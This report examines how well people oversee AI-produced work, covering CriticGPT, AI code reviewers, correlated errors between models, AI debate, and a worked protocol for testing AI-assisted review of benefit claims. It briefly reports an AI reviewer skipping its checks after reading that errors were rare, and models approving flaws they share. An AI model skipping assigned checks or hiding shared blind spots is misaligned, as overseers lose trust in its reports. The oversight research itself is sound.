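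Catch rates are harder to measure for AI-produced work than in radiology or ordinary code review. The model helping the reviewer may also have written the draft, and it may approve a flaw because it repeats the mistake that caused it. Training on ratings also tends to remove the flaws that raters notice and leave those that look right, so natural errors may be harder to spot than any a tester plants. Sometimes no available expert knows the right answer, so nobody can set the reference standard.

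### OpenAI's CriticGPT experiment

In the founding experiment, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise Python code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, then described each bug as if they had found it in code review. OpenAI let them test the altered code on an AI critic and asked them to use bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly, but the request made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

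Other contractors reviewed the altered code without AI. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per example. To score the reviews, a contractor read the description of the planted bug and four unlabelled reviews of the same code, then rated from 1 to 7 how clearly each review pointed out that bug. The contractor separately rated whether each review contained a nitpick or an invented problem.

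Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and less to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs. But the models also invented more problems than people did.

To test people and AI together, the researchers gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft for reviewing ChatGPT output with real errors that an earlier rater had caught. Their reviews were much more complete than those of contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. The assisted contractors reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT but more than contractors working alone. They often deleted the AI's comments and less often added their own.

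The human reviewers seem to have helped mostly by removing CriticGPT's false alarms. If CriticGPT caught 80% of the bugs and the reviewers kept 95% of its correct comments, they would need to find only 20% of the bugs it missed to match the number it caught alone. The paper doesn't report what share of the missed bugs they found.

Choosing bugs that a critic sometimes missed put the AI at a disadvantage, but CriticGPT also had an advantage because it had trained on bugs planted in the same way. That training also taught it to overlook kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The natural errors were easier to find and less severe than the planted ones, as expected, since a person had already caught each of them.

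McAleese and colleagues also looked for flaws that people had missed. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a contractor reread the answer alongside the criticism, and in 24% of these cases the contractor lowered the rating substantially. When second raters saw "flawless" answers without any criticism, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. CriticGPT probably did expose real flaws. But the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, rated by people who had just read an argument against them, so persuasion may account for part of the gap.

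In one test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Automatic tests had already established the right answer. An early version of the critic did not help the contractors significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that it couldn't spot the bugs, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems. Scalable oversight is meant for this situation, so this small negative result deserves more attention than it usually gets.

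### What has changed since 2024

CriticGPT saw one short piece of code at a time. By December 2025, OpenAI's reviewer could search a whole code repository and run the code, and OpenAI used it on every pull request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that these abilities helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms. They also chose to let it miss some issues to reduce false alarms further, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. That is sensible, but it leaves more flaws that only a person can catch, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee.

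The same underlying model wrote the code and reviewed it. Programmers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on AI-written changes, compared with 53% on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on its own model's work. But in their other test, the reviewer found a larger share of the known issues in human-written code than in AI-written code at every budget of computing time. The AI-written bugs may have been harder to find, or the reviewer may have missed the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the code. The test also contained only issues that people had already identified, so it couldn't reveal issues that both people and the AI miss.

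### Experts who check an AI's ratings

In July 2026, a team in Taiwan planted errors in an AI's verdicts instead of in the material. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes an AI judge that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos alone, then saw the AI's ratings and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which gave them 26 usable planted errors. The experts knew the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had tampered with its scores.

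The experts then marked how far they agreed with each AI rating, also from 1 to 5. They gave a 1 or 2 to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings. That is a d′ of about 1.1, roughly half the invoice clerk's. They noticed 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

After seeing a planted error, the experts changed their own rating in 21% of cases, hardly more than the 17% after a correct AI rating. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad rating without revising their own. This is less of a problem than it seems, because the experts had already rated the video, and someone who rightly rejects the AI's score may have nothing to revise. They changed about 65 of their 312 ratings after a planted error, and only about 11 of those moved towards the wrong score, even though the experts had failed to object to more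 than half of the errors.

Rating the videos first therefore seems to have protected the experts' own ratings. An organisation that asks experts only to approve the AI's ratings would not get this protection, because every error the experts failed to notice would go through.

When the experts saw unaltered AI ratings, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Practice may explain some of this improvement, because nobody rated the videos twice without AI. The reference ratings used to measure error also depended partly on the AI, because a researcher settled them after reading the AI's comments. With references based only on the experts' first ratings, the improvement is between 0.05 and 0.10 points instead of 0.14.

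Dong and colleagues let the AI influence the reference because experts can all miss an error that the AI catches. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, but cells copy it earlier, before division starts. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. A majority vote would have counted the AI's correct criticism as a false alarm. Dong and colleagues also left out planted errors that could be recognised only with outside knowledge, so the 44% doesn't cover the errors that these experts were least able to catch.

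### Blind spots that models share

Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments that March to test whether AI reviewers miss the same bugs. In the first, Claude found five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every attempt. In the third, four AI reviewers from three model families examined functions that each broke a rule of a particular industry. They reviewed each function five times without being told the rule.

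| Rule that the function broke | Claude | Codex (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the gas industry's day | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity billing | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

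In nearly every case, a reviewer caught an error on all of its attempts or on none, so running the same reviewer again would hardly have helped. Adding a reviewer from another company would sometimes have helped, since only Gemini caught the fuel bug. But all 20 attempts missed the medical rule that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis.

The fuel bug swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. In all five attempts, Claude missed the bug and stated that the swapped times were the official ones. A model that makes this mistake would presumably write the same bug and then approve it.

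The five bugs were hand-picked, and the panel was less varied than it looks because Amazon Q runs on a Claude model. Zietsman calls the results directional. No people reviewed the functions. A programmer might well miss the medical rule that someone who codes hospital records would probably know.

Larger studies suggest that AI models do make overlapping errors, and that the overlap increases as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including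 those from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different kind of AI judge made errors in the same places.

People's errors overlap less with a model's errors than another model's do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and a model, compared with 0.60 between those of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, they both miss 4% when their misses are unrelated, 10.6% at a correlation of 0.41, and 13.6% at 0.60. So a person can be a better second check than another model of equal accuracy.

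A better source of information may help more than either. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites a test in which several models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while a check using independent sources approved 22.9%. Zietsman found something similar by accident. In an early run, the function descriptions stated the industry rules, so Claude could compare the code with the rules. Zietsman had to rewrite the descriptions to test what Claude knew unaided.

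### What people correct when the AI is wrong

A person's independent errors are useful only if they stay independent when AI helps. Shi and colleagues tested this with 416 online raters and 3,957 items, which included false statements, lies told by AI models and unsafe plans for AI agents. In one form of help, Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the parts it was confident about. The results below are for the majority answer of three raters.

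| Help from | Overall accuracy, without and with help | Accuracy where that AI was wrong, without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 62.5%, 61.7% | 36.7%, 20.6% |
| Gemini | 62.5%, 64.5% | 36.2%, 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Their recognition of detailed unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet and to 84.9% with Gemini. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The AI's errors were also judged by the answer each AI gave on its own, which wasn't always the advice that raters saw. Still, the drops are large, and they resemble the drop among British mammogram readers when their AI missed a cancer.

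The form of help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, using an AI fact-checker that searched the web. Alone, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the human raters' majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The researchers therefore tested several kinds of help on those sentences.

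When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, individual accuracy rose to as much as 86% where the AI was right but fell significantly where it was wrong. When they saw only its search results and quotations, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Evidence lets a person reach a different conclusion from the AI's, which may be why showing it did not lower accuracy.

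Using the AI's verdict where it was confident, and having people judge the other sentences with evidence, gave 91.3% accuracy, better than either alone, but left about 167 wrong labels. Based on the published rates, about 125 of those were on the 1,638 sentences where the AI was confident. No person checked these sentences, so giving people better help on the doubtful ones can't remove those errors.

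In a later round, when the raters had more practice, their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them the AI's full output made them less accurate on the doubtful sentences. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers must keep adapting the help to the people who use it.

### Letting two AIs argue

Another form of help is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that each AI will expose the other's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and claims about little-known science and technology. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate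 between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half of the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise within the debate group was statistically significant, but random guessing would score 50%. The published percentages suggest groups of only about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate worked better than a single adviser for claims about COVID-19. In that study, AI judges given human-like profiles scored 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with mixed results when weaker AI models judged the debates.

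People can easily do better than an adviser that is wrong half of the time, because they gain nothing by trusting it, but real assistants are usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people an older OpenAI model whose own answers were correct on exactly 75% of the questions, and told them that it was right most of the time. After questioning it, people were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers.

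Recchia and colleagues found that reading arguments for both sides first did not improve accuracy overall. It did help on questions the model got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. In their second study, people grew more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers therefore argue that an oversight method should have to do better than simply accepting the AI's answers.

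### Is it enough for the helper to beat the person?

The optimistic argument for scalable oversight is that an AI helper only has to be better than the person at finding flaws, even if it is less capable than the writer. Suppose people alone catch 50% of flaws and an AI flags 80%. A person who accepts every correct flag and finds nothing else will catch 80%. Finding a fault can also be much easier than avoiding one, since a critic needs to find only one mistake while the writer has to get everything right. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer caught a large share of known serious issues with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code.

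This argument depends on the person recognising which flags are correct, which gets harder as the work moves beyond their understanding. It also depends on the AI helper keeping up with the AI that produced the work. Earlier research cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that larger models criticise better but also produce work that is harder to criticise. Another study it cites found that all four methods of oversight succeeded less often as the system being overseen grew stronger. Even a capable helper does not always check the work. Lijo's AI reviewer skipped its checks after reading that errors were rare.

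A helper that catches more flaws than a person on average may still catch fewer of the flaws that matter most. Suppose a batch of AI-written code contains 100 ordinary flaws and five serious ones, and the serious ones come from a factual error that the helper would also make. A person working alone catches 50 of the ordinary flaws and three of the serious ones. The helper flags 80 ordinary flaws and no serious ones. When the person works with the helper, they keep 95% of its correct flags and find 20% of the flaws it missed, so together they catch 80 ordinary flaws and one serious one.

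Reviewers now catch 77% of flaws, up from 50%, but they miss four serious flaws instead of two. On these invented figures, the helper is worth using only if a serious flaw does less than 15 times the harm of an ordinary one. A bug that leaks customer records surely does far more than 15 times the harm of a typo in a log message.

If the person would have missed all five serious flaws anyway, the helper does no direct harm, but the rise in the catch rate comes entirely from other flaws and is no evidence that the output is safe. McAleese and colleagues raise a related concern, that critics used in training may introduce their own consistent biases into people's ratings. Training a model on those ratings would discourage the mistakes that the person and the critic catch, but not the ones that both miss.

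## A protocol for testing assisted review

A hypothetical benefits agency has 60 reviewers who check disability claims before payment. Each reviewer handles 15 files a day, or about 3,300 a year, and one file in fifty has a serious defect. A company offers the agency an AI that reads each file and flags defects, and promises that review will be faster and no less accurate. The agency can test that promise before buying the AI. The figures are invented, but the method works for any team that reviews files, scans or code.

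### State the claim and the flaws that matter

The agency needs a claim that a test could prove wrong. It could claim that reviewers who see the AI's flags take less time per file, and that their catch rate for serious defects falls by less than five percentage points. This is better than claiming that "AI improves review," which is too vague to test.

A defect is serious here if it changes whether the claimant gets paid, or how much. Missing signatures and wrong dates get a separate score, because a large improvement in catching them could hide a decline in catching errors in the medical evidence.

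The agency should then publish its plan, including the analysis it will run, before it collects any data. Otherwise an unwelcome result can go unreported. In *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020) report searching a US trial registry in May 2019 and finding 62 completed AI trials, only seven of which had published results.

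A small pilot is worth running, though it won't reveal every fault. Lijo ran 66 pilot trials before the experiment with AI reviewers, but discovered halfway through the main run that a hidden character in three company names made lookups fail, and he had to repeat 23 trials.

### Measure unassisted review at working speed

Reviewers should work at their own desks, with their usual backlog and about half an hour per file. A quiet room and generous deadlines could make both kinds of review look better than they are, possibly by different amounts. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement from five radiology societies, warns that automation bias may be stronger when a radiologist is tired or a department is understaffed.

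An early baseline also provides the numbers needed to plan the main test. If reviewers catch 80% of 200 known defects, the agency knows its catch rate to within about six points and can see how much individual reviewers differ. But forms, rules and staff change, so the agency shouldn't compare this year's assisted reviewers with last year's baseline. It must instead send some files through unassisted review during the test itself.

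The software should record the time from opening a file to the final decision, including time spent checking flags. Reviewers' own estimates are too unreliable to use instead. Lijo notes that the developers in METR's experiment misjudged their speed-up by about 40 percentage points.

The agency also has to make sure that reviewers in the unassisted group don't use AI. At ICML 2026, many reviewers who were banned from using AI later admitted using it. The organisers had hidden watermarks in the papers to detect AI use, but according to Baumann and colleagues, the watermarks flagged only about 1% of all reviews. A benefits agency can block chatbots on work computers, but it should also ask reviewers afterwards, anonymously, whether they used one.

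### Assign the work at random

The test has three conditions: reviewers work without AI, see its flags from the start, or see them only after recording a verdict. In the last condition, the software keeps the original verdict even if the reviewer changes it after seeing the flags. If those original verdicts miss more defects than verdicts from the condition without AI, merely expecting help has made reviewers search less well.

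The agency could assign each reviewer permanently to one condition, but a few unusually good reviewers in one group could distort the result. It could instead assign each file at random, so that reviewers switch between working with and without the AI during the day. Habits formed on assisted files might carry over to unassisted ones.

A compromise is a crossover design, in which every reviewer works under all three conditions for four weeks each. The conditions can follow one another in six orders, and the agency randomly assigns ten reviewers to each order. This doesn't remove carry-over completely, but the agency can check for it by comparing the unassisted work of reviewers who started without AI with that of reviewers who had already used it.

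The AI must not change during the twelve weeks. Even an unchanged language model can give different answers to the same question, so the agency should run the AI once on each test file, store the output and show every assisted reviewer the same flags.

### Include files where the AI is right, wrong and silent

A test that contains only the AI's successes measures how well people follow good advice. The agency needs five kinds of file.

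| File | What the AI shows | What the file measures |
|---|---|---|
| Defective | A flag on the defect | How often reviewers keep a correct flag |
| Defective | Nothing | How often they find a defect in a file that looks clean |
| Defective | Only a flag on something harmless | Whether a false flag draws attention away from the defect |
| Sound | A false flag | How often they accept a bad flag |
| Sound | Nothing | How often they raise a false alarm unprompted |

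The test should ideally use the AI's real mistakes. To find them, the agency can run the AI on a large pool of defective files and sort the files by how the AI handled each one. Inventing bad advice is easier, but reviewers may respond differently to mistakes that the real product would never make.

The agency should aim for perhaps a third natural defects and plant the rest. Its records of appeals and overpayments contain natural defects that reviewers once missed, and those files can go to reviewers who have never seen them. Because planted defects can mislead, Lijo planned to check them against natural ones, but 140 AI drafts contained no natural defects. The agency should report results for the two kinds separately. If the AI seems to help reviewers catch planted defects but hinder them on natural ones, the results for natural defects deserve more weight.

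### Score blind and report four results together

Experts who have not seen the AI's output decide which files are defective, and later judge whether any new defect reported by a reviewer or the AI is real. The scorers shouldn't know whether a report came from an assisted review. Removing the label may not be enough, because assisted reviewers often copy the AI's phrasing. A standard form with only the page number and a few words about the defect makes the source harder to guess.

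Counting false alarms takes fairly little work because the experts only need to check the files that reviewers rejected. Since 98% of ordinary files have no serious defect, dividing the number of wrong rejections by the total number of files gives nearly the right rate.

Suppose the test produces these results.

| | No AI | Flags first | Flags after a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per file | 30 | 22 | 31 |
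| Catch rate, defects the AI flags | 85% | 95% | 96% |
| Catch rate, defects the AI misses | 60% | 40% | 58% |
| Catch rate, all defects | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 6% | 6% |

The overall rates assume that the AI flags 80% of defects. When reviewers see the flags first, they save eight minutes a file and catch more defects overall, so the company has kept its promise. But they find only 40% of the defects the AI misses, compared with 60% when they work without it. As with the invoice clerk, the overall gain would disappear if the AI got worse. In this case, that would happen if it flagged fewer than about 73% of defects. Showing the flags only after reviewers have given a verdict preserves nearly all of their own ability to find defects and catches the most defects overall, but it saves no time.

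If the agency decides to show flags first only for the types of claim on which the AI did best, it should choose those types with one set of files and test them on another. Some types will have done well by luck. Lijo simulated this effect with 200 tasks that each had a true success rate of 80%, and labelled a task reliable if at least nine of ten attempts succeeded. About 37% of the tasks qualified, and their average success rate appeared to be 93%. When he chose tasks using half of the attempts and measured them on the other half, the average was the correct 80%.

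The test also can't show what share of files the AI saved time on, because a reviewer can't read the same file afresh twice. It can establish at most an average saving. Lijo calculated that METR's data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

### How many defects the test needs

The claim allows a loss of less than five points. To test it, the agency needs enough defects to tell no loss from a five-point loss. If both groups truly catch a share p of defects, the number each group must read is

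n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × p(1 − p) / margin²

The 1.96 gives a one-sided 2.5% test, so a tool with a true loss of five points would pass only one time in 40. The 1.28 gives 90% power, so a tool with no loss would pass nine times in ten. With p at 0.80 and a margin of 0.05, n is about 1,345.

If 2% of files are defective, reviewers would have to read about 67,000 ordinary files per condition to encounter 1,345 defects. Three conditions would use up a full year of the agency's work, and experts would then have to recheck nearly every file to find out which were defective. Testers therefore plant flaws or add files already known to be defective.

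The formula also treats every reading as independent, although some reviewers are better than others. Suppose each reviewer reads 20 defects and the correlation between two readings by the same person is 0.05. The required number of defects per condition then grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, to about 2,620, which takes 131 reviewers. At this correlation, separate groups of 67 or fewer reviewers could never reach 90% power, however many files they read.

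An agency with 60 reviewers has too few to compare separate groups, but it can still use a crossover design, in which each reviewer works both with and without AI assistance. Differences in general ability cancel out because each reviewer is compared with themselves.

| Design | Defects read per condition | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Every reading independent | 1,345 | not counted |
| Separate groups, 20 defects each | about 2,620 | 131 per condition |
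| Crossover, AI affects everyone equally | about 1,280 | 60 in total, 22 defects each per condition |
| Crossover, AI's effect varies between reviewers | about 1,550 | 60 in total, 26 defects each per condition |

The last row assumes that the AI's effect varies between reviewers, with a standard deviation of five points. That row matters if the agency wants the result to hold for future staff as well as the current 60.

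The crossover figures also assume that each reviewer reads different defects. Reusing a small set would be cheaper, but as in radiology reader studies, extra readers can't make up for too few cases. If the AI's effect varies between defects with a standard deviation of 20 points, using 100 defects gives a standard error of at least two points, but the test needs a standard error of about 1.5.

Whichever design the agency chooses, its analysis must allow for differences between reviewers. In Lijo's simulations with 16 workers, intervals meant to contain the true answer 95% of the time did so only 88% of the time when the method treated tasks as independent. A method that recalculated the result leaving out one worker at a time and allowed for the small number of workers reached 95%. The choice of method can change a conclusion. METR's published interval for the slowdown with AI runs from 1.6%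 to 39.0%, while Lijo's runs from −0.2% to 41.6%, which just includes zero.

### Why AI-missed flaws need extra places

If the AI flags 80% of defects, it misses only 269 of 1,345. A sample that small would measure a change in reviewers' catch rate on missed defects only to within about eight points either way. Ruling out a ten-point drop from a 60% baseline, with the same power as before, would take about 505 missed defects per condition. Because the AI misses only 20% of defects, collecting that many would require more than 2,500 defects per condition.

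The agency can get enough defects that the AI misses much more easily by making them half of the test defects. The overall catch rate must then be reweighted to the natural 80:20 mix of flagged and missed defects, which makes it a little less precise. The crossover therefore needs 30 defects per reviewer in each condition instead of 26, with 15 flagged and 15 missed. The test can then rule out a loss of about eight points on missed defects as well as a five-point loss overall.

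Across the three conditions, each reviewer would get 90 extra defective files among 900 ordinary ones. This would raise the share of defective files from 2% to about 11%, which could make reviewers more alert than usual. Spreading the test over a year instead of twelve weeks would keep the share below 5%, but the results would come later and the AI would be more likely to change during the test.

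### Choosing the margin

A margin should reflect how much harm an escaped defect does. The agency has about 4,000 defective files a year, so a five-point loss would let through 200 more. The share of defects that escape would rise from 20% to 25%, a relative increase of a quarter. MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, allowed a relative increase of one fifth.

The break-even calculation gives an upper limit:

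largest margin = minutes saved per file / (prevalence × minutes of harm per escaped defect)

Suppose assisted review saves eight minutes per item and 2% of items contain a defect. If an escaped defect is as bad as losing 8,000 minutes, or about 133 hours, the limit is a five-point drop in the detection rate. A sensible margin is well below that, because at the limit the extra escaped defects could cancel out all the time saved.

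If a wrongful refusal leaves someone without income for months, the agency might put the harm at five times that amount. The limit then falls to one point, and n rises to about 33,600 defects per condition, which is more than a team of 60 can test. For the most serious defects, it makes more sense to keep an unassisted second reviewer than to rely on a trial that can't detect a one-point loss.

A smaller organisation may be able to rule out only a ten-point loss, which requires about a quarter as many defects. It should then say that the test could not rule out a nine-point loss. It would be dishonest to call a ten-point loss acceptable because the budget ran out. The agency should set its margin before seeing any results, preferably with advice from people who represent claimants, because claimants bear most of the harm.

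Reports often omit the margin and say only that the difference "was not significant". Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 defects without AI and 35 of 50 with it. The ten-point loss isn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 27-point loss to a seven-point gain, so the test was too small to rule out a large loss. With 6,000 defects per group, a fall from 80% to 78% would be statistically significant but still well within a five-point margin.

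An AI can also fail the test without doing much harm. With 1,345 independent readings per group, it passes only if the observed loss is below about two points. If the true loss is two points, the AI will fail about half the time, so the agency may want a larger test if it expects a small loss.

### Checks after launch

The results apply only to the version of the AI and the mix of files tested. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, warn that even small differences between the data an AI was trained on and the data it is used on can change its performance significantly. If the agency decides to show flags first, four checks would help it notice when the results no longer hold.

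An organization can keep adding hidden defective files, mainly ones that the AI misses. With 60 reviewers, one file per reviewer per month gives 180 a quarter, enough to measure the team's catch rate on such defects to within about seven points. A fall from 40% to 25% would be obvious, but a fall to 36% would not.

Hidden files test only whether people catch the kinds of defect that testers thought of, so the agency should also have experts fully re-review a random sample of passed files without seeing the AI's output. At a catch rate of 84%, about three or four in every 1,000 passed files contain a serious defect.

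If the experts find no defects in the sample, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the share of files that are defective. If that share is p, the chance of finding no defects in n files is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding none in 1,000 files therefore means, with 95% confidence, that no more than 0.3% are defective. Finding one defect raises the limit to 0.47%, and finding two raises it to 0.63%. For this agency, a limit of 0.3% would mean up to 550 escaped defects a year and a catch rate of at least 86%. If the experts overlook a fifth of defects, the sample is equivalent to only 800 files, and the minimum catch rate drops to about 83%.

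The same rule can be used to decide when review may be unnecessary. None of Lijo's 140 AI drafts contained an error, which puts the drafting model's error rate below 2.1% if the drafts are treated as independent. At the costs he had set, a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. An AI reviewer had checked every line of 20 of those drafts and corrected nothing. Drafting plus review cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model do the whole job. Lijo could have justified stopping the review, but only because someone had counted the errors in the drafts.

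Each reviewer should also work without AI for one randomly chosen week per quarter, which gives up about 8% of the time saved. If reviewers catch fewer errors in these weeks than they did on equally difficult files before launch, they may be losing skill. The baseline must be measured before launch because a later one could already reflect lost skill, as the Polish colonoscopy study illustrates.

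When the supplier changes the model, the agency can run the new version on its stored test files the same day. It should look at which defects the new version misses as well as how many. If the AI still flags 80% of defects but misses a different 20%, reviewers' old catch rate on missed defects no longer applies. The agency should run a smaller test with reviewers after any such change, and also after a new claim form or a change in the rules. The supplier should never see the test files, because it could tune the product to them.

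### Cost, secrecy and fairness to staff

The main test uses 5,400 readings of defective files. At half an hour each, they take 2,700 hours. Preparing 1,800 different files at half an hour each takes another 900 hours, and scoring takes 900 more if two people each spend five minutes on every report. The total of 4,500 hours is nearly three years of one person's time. Saving eight minutes on each of 198,000 files would free about 26,400 hours a year, so the test takes about 17% of the hours it is expected to free in the first year. That seems reasonable for a large agency. An office with six reviewers would do better to join a shared test with similar offices.

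The extra test files take each reviewer about six working days over the quarter, so claimants wait longer unless the agency brings in more staff. Test files should be altered copies of closed claims with the personal details changed, and the payment system must block payments on them.

As at the airport, staff should know that some files are hidden tests but not which ones, and the agency should say what it will do with the results. Staff will tell each other about a memorable fake claim, so the agency has to retire test files after a while.

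The test is too small to judge individual reviewers fairly. With 30 defects per condition, a reviewer with a true catch rate of 80% could score 67% or 93% by chance. Using these scores for discipline would punish people for bad luck and encourage them to hunt for test files or reject anything doubtful. The agency should publish results for the whole team and give each reviewer private feedback on what they missed.

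The organization also has to look at its own targets. If managers reward the number of files closed each day, reviewers have good reason to accept a clean AI report without searching for defects themselves. A low catch rate on defects the AI missed would then reflect management's targets as much as the AI's influence.

### What guidelines and laws require

Of the main guidelines and laws that apply to such tests, only the US rules for certain medical devices require evidence that people perform better with the AI. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. The guidance isn't binding, but it explains a binding rule for some of these products, including those that look for breast cancer on mammograms or tooth decay on X-rays. Their makers must submit test results showing that the device improves readers' performance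 when used as instructed.

The FDA advises designers to consider whether the device's marks appear during the reading or afterwards, how many there are and what they look like. It accepts that a field trial may be impractical when a disease is very rare. A summary by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) adds that studies should compare readings with and without the device and set their hypotheses and endpoints in advance.

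Requiring an improvement is stricter than allowing a small loss, but the improvement can be an average, so readers could meet the standard while finding fewer of the cancers the device misses. The guidance also excludes software that only sorts cases by urgency, although a low priority could make a reader less careful.

Medical researchers have written several reporting guidelines, which list what authors should describe but don't set a standard to reach. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers studies of how accurately an AI detects a condition. Researchers who use the STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist report who the intended users are, whether the people who set the reference standard could see the AI's results, and whether the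 share of cases with the condition matches the share in the population the AI is meant for.

None of its 40 numbered items covers how accurate those users are with and without the AI. Researchers are to report an analysis of the AI's errors only if they did one. In one research team's completed copy, the entries for sample size and error analysis are blank.

Randomised trials have two guidelines of their own. SPIRIT-AI, by Cruz Rivera and colleagues, covers plans written before a trial, and CONSORT-AI covers reports of finished trials. Under CONSORT-AI, authors should explain how the AI's output contributed to decisions, name the version they used and describe any analysis of its errors. If they did no such analysis, they must explain why, which is a stricter requirement than STARD-AI's. A trial report could still follow CONSORT-AI and describe every error the AI made without stating how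 many of those errors people caught.

DECIDE-AI, the guideline by Vasey and colleagues, is for small, early trials in which the AI already affects patients' care. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones, with the most emphasis on the people using the system, how they differ and how they interact with it. It doesn't prescribe a study design. An expert panel dropped two proposed items on health economics, which many members saw as a separate matter. If a tool is meant to save time, though, the cost of reviewers' time and of any additional missed flaws belongs in the same report as accuracy.

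The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum rate for catching errors or require a test of whether overseers notice them.

Its most concrete requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. But the second check may add little if both people have seen the same AI result.

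These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include deciding who qualifies for public benefits. For AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Models of a system already on the market by the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting them until their design changes significantly. The regulation also softened the duty to train staff. Organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

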